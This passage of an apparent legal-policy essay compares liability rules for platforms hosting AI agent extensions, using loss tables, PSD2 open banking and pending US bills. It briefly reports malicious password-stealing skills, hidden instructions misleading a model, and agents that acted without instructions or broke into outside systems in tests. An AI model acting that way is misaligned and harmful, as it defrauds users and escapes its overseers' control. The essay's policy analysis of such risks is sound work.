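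Security worries about agents in customers' accounts are well supported. Bank sources told Mills (*Scoop*, 2026) that some of these agents seemed to act without instructions, and that banks often could not tell whether a customer had authorised an agent. Morgan Stanley, which also blocks outside agents, said it had not seen rogue agents on its own platforms.

But banks may also want to keep their customers' deposits. An agent could move savings out of an account that pays little interest, and The Business Index's *Jamie Dimon Warns Savers Off the AI Bots That Threaten Bank Profits* (2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that £700 billion could leave low-interest accounts in Britain. Mills found that most banks have allowed, or are moving towards allowing, agents to read account data without acting on it. This policy fits both explanations, because it prevents an agent from stealing money and also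 from moving the customer's savings to a better account.

There is some support for a third explanation, liability. American Banker's *Why JPMorgan Payments has been 'pretty quiet' on agentic commerce* reports that adding an agent to a purchase complicates long-established rules about who pays when something goes wrong, and that the industry must solve this before such purchases become common. Autonomous purchases may therefore appear first on shops' own websites, through the shops' own agents. That system would be more closed, partly because liability is unsettled.

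Even so, nobody has shown that liability caused any of these restrictions. The banks' public explanations emphasise security, and the AI companies have not explained their bans on payments. There are no internal documents like those that revealed Apple's motive for its 27 per cent commission, and nobody has compared similar platforms under different liability rules.

Some companies open their platforms to outside AI assistants but limit what the assistants can do. In August 2026, the German bank Scalable Capital let customers connect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to its investment platform. Customers must approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. The customer therefore has a chance to stop a bad trade, and a thief who takes control of the assistant can't simply empty the account.

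Meta and the customer service company Sierra are developing Poppy, a protocol that lets an agent identify itself and prove that it has the customer's permission. The response of American banks may help to show why they block agents. If they start admitting agents that use Poppy, the blocks were probably about security. If they keep blocking those agents but still let customers move the same money by hand, a wish to keep deposits would become a more likely explanation.

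## Comparing the rules: which keep platforms careful and open

Contracts now mostly determine who pays when an extension does harm, but legislators could change that. The history of implants, robots, websites and marketplaces suggests seven possible rules. The extension's maker stays liable for the harm it causes under all of them, so the rules differ in what the platform owes.

### Seven rules

1. Full platform liability. The victim may collect the whole loss from the platform, however careful it was, and the platform may then claim the money back from the maker. If the maker can't pay, the platform bears the loss. The platform has no specific duties, because the prospect of paying is supposed to make it careful. It could try to escape by putting its directory into a separate company with few assets.

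2. Full immunity. The victim can claim only from the maker and bears whatever the maker can't pay. The platform need not do anything. It could abuse the rule by having a friendly outside firm publish its riskiest tools.

3. Immunity limited to what outsiders add. The platform pays for faults in its own product, which it must make reasonably safe, but not for faults in an extension. For those, the maker pays what it can and the victim bears the rest. Calo's selective immunity for robots is of this type. A platform could exploit it by leaving safety features for outsiders to supply.

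4. Protection until notice. The maker pays first, and the victim bears the rest of any loss that happens before the platform learns of the danger. The platform must then remove the extension promptly or pay for later losses that the maker can't cover. Hua and Spier point out that the EU's Digital Services Act protects platforms from liability for users' illegal content in a similar way, as long as they are unaware of it. A platform could make complaints hard to file.

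5. Protection conditional on duties. The maker pays first. The platform owes nothing if it carries out a published list of duties, but if it neglects one and a loss results, it pays what the maker can't. It could comply on paper only, for instance by keeping activity logs that nobody can read.

6. Capped residual liability. The maker pays first, the platform pays the rest up to a fixed sum, and the victim bears anything above that. The platform has no other duty. If the cap applies to each extension, a platform could bundle ten extensions into one. If the cap depends on the fees an extension brings in, the platform could charge nothing.

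7. Open access with compulsory insurance. The platform must admit every maker that meets a published security standard and either holds insurance or posts a bond, which is money set aside for claims. The insurer or bond pays first, up to a limit. The maker owes the rest, and the victim bears what it can't pay. A platform could admit outsiders through an interface so slow that users give up on them.

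### Three losses under the seven rules

Suppose the two-person firm, which has $200,000, lists the bill-paying extension and one of three things happens. The extension might pay 500 forged invoices of $5,000 each over ten weeks, for a total of $2.5 million. It might erase 400 families' photographs in one night, which cost $800,000 to restore. Or it might send a home robot into a visitor, whose injury costs $600,000. Suppose also that the platform's own product is sound and that the law allows claims for all three kinds of loss, which many laws today do not.

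The table shows how much the victims have to bear if the platform does what the rule requires and no more. It rests on four further assumptions:

- Users report the forged invoices after two weeks and 100 payments, and a platform that must respond to complaints removes the extension that day.
- The list of duties limits each payment to a new payee to $200 and keeps deleted files for 30 days, in which time 300 of the 400 families notice the loss. It also slows the robot, but not enough to save the visitor.
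- The cap is $500,000 a year for each extension.
- The compulsory insurance policy pays up to $1 million.

| Rule | Forged invoices | Photographs | Visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full platform liability | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Full immunity | $2.3 million | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Immunity limited to what outsiders add | $2.3 million | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Protection until notice | $300,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 |
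| Protection conditional on duties | $0 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Capped residual liability | $1.8 million | $100,000 | $0 |
| Open access with compulsory insurance | $1.3 million | $0 | $0 |

A complaint helps when harm builds up slowly, as with the invoices, but it comes too late for families who lose everything in one night and for the first person a robot injures. The duties instead keep the loss small enough for the firm to pay. With a $200 limit, the 500 forged invoices cost $100,000 in total, and families lose nothing if they can still recover their deleted files.

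A platform under full liability would have good reason to adopt the same $200 limit on its own, since the limit would cut its bill for the invoices from $2.3 million to nothing. The duties look better than full liability only if full liability would lead the platform to shut the extension out.

### Five tests

| Rule | Do victims recover their losses? | Does the platform gain by screening? | Does the maker gain by taking care? | Can a small maker enter? | Does reviewing leave the platform worse off than ignoring? |
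|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full platform liability | yes, if the platform can pay | yes | little | only if the platform accepts the risk | no |
| Full immunity | only what the maker has | little | little | yes | no |
| Immunity limited to what outsiders add | fully only if the platform's product was at fault | little | little | yes | no, unless the review draws it into designing the extension |
| Protection until notice | fully only for losses after notice | little | little | yes | often |
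| Protection conditional on duties | fully only if the platform neglected a duty | yes, up to the required level | somewhat | yes, if duties are light for harmless extensions | no, if the law protects extra checks |
| Capped residual liability | up to the cap | yes, until losses reach the cap | little | more easily than under full liability | no |
| Open access with compulsory insurance | up to the policy limit | little | yes, if premiums reflect risk | yes, if it can afford the cover | no |

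Most of the rules give the maker about the same reason to take care, because a firm with $200,000 can never lose more than $200,000. Compulsory insurance is the exception. In the earlier example, a $50,000 security review could cut the firm's premium from at least $250,000 to about $2,500, so a firm that must have insurance would pay for the review. But the review and the premium together may cost more than a small extension ever earns, so the same requirement could keep small makers out.

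Protecting platforms until they receive notice does worst on the last test. A platform that scans an extension and finds something odd has arguably received notice, so it may prefer not to scan. Europe's consent rule has a similar weakness, since a platform that approves an extension can become liable for it. Legislators could provide that a review alone does not count as notice, but that a platform loses protection if it ignores a specific danger the review uncovered.

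A cap can also weaken a platform's incentive to prevent losses. In the forged-invoice example, the firm can't pay $2.3 million of the loss, and the platform owes $500,000 of that. A review that prevented $1 million of forged payments would save the platform nothing, because the unpaid loss would still be far above the cap. If the platform instead owed 90 per cent of whatever the firm couldn't pay, the same review would save it $900,000. Hua and Spier's formula suggests a share of this kind, usually a little below the full unpaid loss. However, a cap lets the platform know the most it could owe, and an insurer can quote a price for covering it. DuPont had no such limit on its liability when it decided to leave the implant market.

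The best argument for immunity is that it keeps small makers on the platform without any paperwork. Technology Liberation Front's *A Section 230 for the “Makers” Movement* (2016) argues for extending immunity to makers of robots, 3D printers and virtual reality equipment, because it nearly always makes more sense to pursue the person who misused a tool than the company that made it. That works when the person can pay, but in the table, immunity leaves victims of the forged invoices $2.3 million short.

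The essay also describes a way to compensate victims without lawsuits against the company. In 1986, after lawsuits threatened to cause vaccine shortages, the US Congress set up a no-fault fund for people injured by vaccines. A levy of $2.50 on each of a million installations would pay for all the forged invoices. But a flat levy gives nobody a reason to be careful, and the essay acknowledges that nobody can know the right size for such a fund until some harm has occurred. Its author doubts that most of these technologies would need one.

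### Minimum duties for extension marketplaces

Protection conditional on duties depends on what the duties are. Bouzoukas has proposed a list for extension marketplaces. It starts from four questions that a marketplace should be able to answer from its own records: what ran, what access it had at the time, what it changed, and when it stopped. The six duties are to:

- verify who published each extension and track its versions, so that a publisher can't hide by uploading it again;
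- state in plain language what an extension can access and do, and give it only the permissions it needs;
- run sensitive actions in a limited mode at first, with controls against rapid, repeated changes;
- show users a readable history of what ran and what it did;
- be able to disable an extension, or one of its permissions, quickly and completely; and
- remove abusive extensions within a stated time and notify the people affected.

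Bouzoukas wants consumer protection agencies, government buyers and regulators of fields such as finance to enforce these duties. The proposal does not link them to damages. To turn them into a condition for protection from liability, legislators would have to add a procedure, which might run like this for a user who has lost $5,000:

1. The user shows that the extension ran and that the money went to the wrong account.
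2. The platform produces its records within 30 days. If it can't, it loses its protection for this loss.
3. The court compares the records with the list of duties. If a neglected duty contributed to the loss, the platform pays whatever the maker can't.
4. If the platform did everything on the list, the court dismisses it from the case, and the user pursues the maker.

The second step puts the burden on the company that controls the evidence. The fourth step copies the Biomaterials Act's early dismissal, because even a platform that wins its cases can face heavy legal costs. Without early dismissal, lawyers could argue for years about whether a disclosure was plain enough or a removal quick enough.

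Answers to the four questions would settle disputes over a harmful update or a swapped account number. Determining whether hidden instructions misled the model would also require a log of what the model read. Such a log would contain copies of the user's private messages, making it a target for theft. The platform could keep it for only a few weeks, or store it on the user's own computer.

The duty to disable extensions is the hardest to reconcile with openness. A company that runs its assistant on its own servers can stop calling an extension within minutes. An open-source agent on a user's computer may have no operator able to do that. Installed copies of the malicious Postmark tool, for instance, kept running after its developer had deleted the original. A law requiring complete remote shutdown would favour closed, centrally run assistants. A milder version would require the agent to check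 a public blocklist before running an extension, but let users override it. The platform would not be liable to users who did so.

Bouzoukas also wants marketplaces to publish two figures: the percentage of extensions with verified publishers and clear disclosures, and the typical time taken to disable and remove an extension once someone has identified it as malicious. Because companies can game such figures, Bouzoukas calls for independent reviewers to check them against a sample of the underlying records.

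Even honest records wouldn't prevent every distortion. A directory with 900 verified extensions and 100 unverified ones can raise its score from 90 to 100 per cent by deleting the 100, and it can improve its response time by removing any extension that draws a complaint. Publishing how many extensions it refuses, and how many refusals it reverses on appeal, would make these distortions easier to see.

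Any fixed list of duties will also become outdated as attackers change their methods. One fake skill passed three security audits. A platform that had met every duty on the list would owe nothing for a skill like that, so it would have no financial reason to run a fourth audit. Full liability would give it a reason to, because it would have to pay for the harm the skill caused.

### Duties that rise with an extension's permissions

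Fixed duties cost small platforms more per user. If compliance costs $500,000 a year, a platform with 10 million users pays 5 cents per user, while one with 10,000 pays $50. Bouzoukas accepts that minimum standards can protect established companies if compliance comes to mean buying a proprietary badge, but replies that these duties are basic, feasible for smaller marketplaces, and verifiable by outsiders. This is convincing for signatures and disclosures, which software can largely handle, but less convincing for rapid removal, which may require someone on call overnight.

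One solution is to exempt small platforms. Senator Mark Warner's draft bill on AI agents applied its access duties only to online platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers, according to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026). A similar threshold for extension marketplaces would probably have exempted ClawHub, where attackers published hundreds of password-stealing skills while the marketplace was still new.

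Legislators could instead make the duties depend on what an extension is able to do.

| What the extension can do | Duties that apply, in addition to those above |
|---|---|
| read public information | verified publisher and plain disclosure |
| read private files or messages | version tracking and a history the user can read |
| change or delete data | limited mode, a period for undoing changes, and rapid disabling |
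| move money or machines | confirmation of new payees or speed limits near people, and insurance or a bond |

A directory that listed only weather reports and train times might then spend $20,000 a year, or $2 for each of its 10,000 users. The two-person firm could immediately list a tool that files bills, and add payments once it could afford insurance.

The duties would have to depend on what an extension can do rather than what its maker declares, since most skill makers don't list the tools their skills use. The platform would therefore have to block any power that a maker had not declared. Extensions can also be more dangerous together. For example, an email tool that only reads messages could leak the invoices a fraudster needs to make a payment tool accept a fraudulent request.

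The scheme gives platforms a reason to limit extensions to lower levels of access, which are cheaper to supervise. This reduces openness, but by less than refusing the makers altogether would.

It also leaves the visitor in the example $400,000 short, even though the platform did everything on the list. Insurance at the highest level of access would cover the shortfall if the policy were large enough. Alternatively, a platform that complied could earn a cap on its liability instead of complete protection. It would pay the visitor the missing $400,000, within its $500,000 limit, while a platform that neglected its duties could owe the full loss. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) examines the limits of several approaches to liability for AI agents and likewise recommends more work on combining them.

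### Open banking in Europe

Leaving platforms to decide which makers to admit has a cost even where liability is not a concern. Hua and Spier cite a 2022 study by Teh, which found that a marketplace may host too many sellers or too few, depending on how it charges them. European payment law takes the decision away from the platform. Since 2018, Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation* explains, the second Payment Services Directive, or PSD2, has regulated payment services in the EU. Banks there have to accept orders from a payment initiation service, a company that makes payments from a customer's bank account at the customer's request. The bank is the platform in this arrangement, and the bill-paying extension would be the add-on. It works as follows:

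1. The service obtains permission from a national regulator, which requires insurance or a comparable guarantee against its liabilities. The European Banking Authority has published criteria for the minimum amount, in EBA's *Guidelines on the criteria on how to stipulate the minimum monetary amount* (2017).
2. The customer chooses the service. The bank must treat its orders like the customer's own unless it has an objective reason not to, and can't insist on a contract with the service.
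3. The service identifies itself to the bank for every payment. It may not hold the customer's money or alter the amount or the payee.
4. If the customer did not authorise a payment, the bank refunds it by the end of the next business day. The bank may hold back only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them in writing to the authorities.
5. If the service was responsible, it must repay the bank immediately. The service has to prove that its own part of the transaction worked properly.

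The bank may block a service only for well-evidenced reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access. It must report the refusal to the regulator and restore access when those reasons no longer apply. American banks that block outside AI agents do not have to justify doing so in this way.

The customer doesn't have to find out which company's software failed, because the bank and the service settle that between them. If the service and its insurer can't repay the bank, the bank bears the loss. In that respect PSD2 resembles full platform liability and protects victims better than insurance alone. In the earlier example, the insurance policy left victims of the forged invoices $1.3 million short. If the platform had to refund them first, it would bear that loss instead. PSD2 also largely rules out the response predicted in the chilling argument, since the bank can't refuse access to outside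 services to avoid the risk.

However, the refund covers only payments that the customer did not authorise. If a malicious extension swaps the account number, the customer never agreed to that payment and should get the money back. If the customer saw the fraudster's account on a confirmation screen and approved it, the payment was authorised, however convincing the forgery. The "Allow always" button is a less clear case. Customers can consent in advance to a series of payments, in a form they have agreed with the bank, but courts would have to decide whether one general click was enough. A customer whose gross negligence led to an unauthorised payment may also lose the refund.

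Small makers must go through the regulator's approval process as well as pay for insurance. In *PSD2 Insurance for AISPS and PISPS*, the insurance broker Howden says it created what it believes was the first policy to meet the PSD2 requirement. It also says it arranges cover for most of the firms authorised in Britain, where the rules also applied. This is sales material, but it suggests that a legal requirement can create a new kind of insurance, and that new firms may depend on very few suppliers of it.

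PSD2 has had mixed results. According to a Council of the EU document, the EU's evaluation of the law found shortcomings in how far it had lowered barriers for third-party providers, so a legal right of access did not remove all the obstacles to entry. The evaluation also raised concerns about new types of fraud. It is less clear whether third-party access contributed to this fraud, because PSD2 covers payments in general and fraudsters can trick customers who use only their own bank's app. A better test would compare new entrants, fraud losses and disputed refunds under PSD2 with those in countries where banks may refuse access to third-party providers.

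The EU is adding duties to the right of access. On 29 October 2026, the Council adopted its positions on a new directive and a new Payment Services Regulation by 27 votes to none (Berryman 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). Parliament must still hold its second reading, so neither is law yet. According to Mondaq, a provider's failure to monitor transactions will affect who receives a refund under the regulation. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably in late 2028 at the earliest, and rules on verifying payees will apply six months later. Companies that supply technology to payment firms may also become liable when their systems contribute to fraud, according to Morrison Foerster. Depending on the final wording, that could include an AI company whose assistant places the orders.

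### American proposals

No American bill on who pays for harm caused by extensions appears to have become law by early December 2026. On 3 August, the law firm Steptoe's tracker of selected federal AI bills (2026) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. But several proposals resemble one of the seven rules.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, is closest to residual liability without a cap. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over the harm they cause, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous products. Deployers, who put a system to use, would be liable if they substantially modified it or deliberately misused it, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. A deployer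 could also ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer was available and solvent, the National Law Review reports.

If the two-person firm's extension contained AI, the firm would be a developer and the platform might be a deployer. If the firm went bankrupt, the platform could no longer avoid liability this way. If the extension were an ordinary payment program, the Act might not cover it. The Act would also limit strict liability when a deployer had made a major unauthorised change to the system, as PolicyRisk explains. This is a limited form of immunity for what others add. The Act would apply to suits filed after it passed even if the harm came earlier, but that provision would do nothing for safety because new liability can't change past conduct. The bill has gained cosponsors, including Senators Peter Welch and Angus King in March 2026, but it is still in the Senate Judiciary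 Committee according to the latest records. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill would override state laws only where they conflict with it.

Illinois's SB 3444 would shield AI developers from liability if they meet certain duties, but only for disasters. It would cover the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, according to a Wired report quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). A developer of the most advanced models would not be liable for such harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. According to Cutinello, to qualify it would have to follow EU safety requirements or reach an agreement with a federal agency, and publish those requirements and a transparency report. All three losses in the example are far below the bill's thresholds. The duties are also much less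 specific than those Bouzoukas proposes, since publishing a report would not help anyone trace or stop a particular extension.

PPC Land reports that OpenAI supports SB 3444 and Anthropic opposes it. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. As of the spring, the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) was on 18 February, when the Senate referred the bill to a panel on AI and social media. There is no sign that it has passed since. A rival bill, SB 3261, would make developers liable when their models cause a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

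Warner's AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, introduced in July 2026, would require access as open banking does, but without the compensation. Large online platforms would have to let users' chosen agents act for them on fair and non-discriminatory terms. The agents' providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, and keep records of what the agents did. Platforms would have to report refusals to the FTC, and agents' providers could appeal. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not specify who bears the loss when an authenticated agent does something its user never approved, or when an agent's actions legally bind the user. The firm's summary mentions no refunds or compulsory insurance like those in Europe. A bank forced to admit agents on those terms would have less control over its risk and no new source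 of money to cover it. The firm described the bill as pending in the Senate Commerce Committee.

Other proposals respond to AI agents that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. Hawley's plan would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Unless other laws applied, platforms would be almost fully immune from liability for ordinary carelessness. On 1 October, Roll Call described the bill as upcoming, but Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported the same day that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced it. At a Senate hearing that week, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability for AI developers.

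*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. These ideas concern what a company's own agent does, so they would help the user who paid a forged invoice only if a court blamed the agent and not the extension.

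Two broader proposals rely on a general duty of care, under which a court or an official would decide what precautions were reasonable. According to Stone, Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 discussion draft would impose this duty on both developers and deployers and make them liable for foreseeable harm. The draft most closely resembles protection conditional on duties, except that a platform would not know in advance exactly what those duties were.

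In September, senators were also discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That power would not in itself compensate anyone. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, it could remove measures such as California's AB 316, which stops companies from arguing that their AI acted on its own, without providing another route to compensation.
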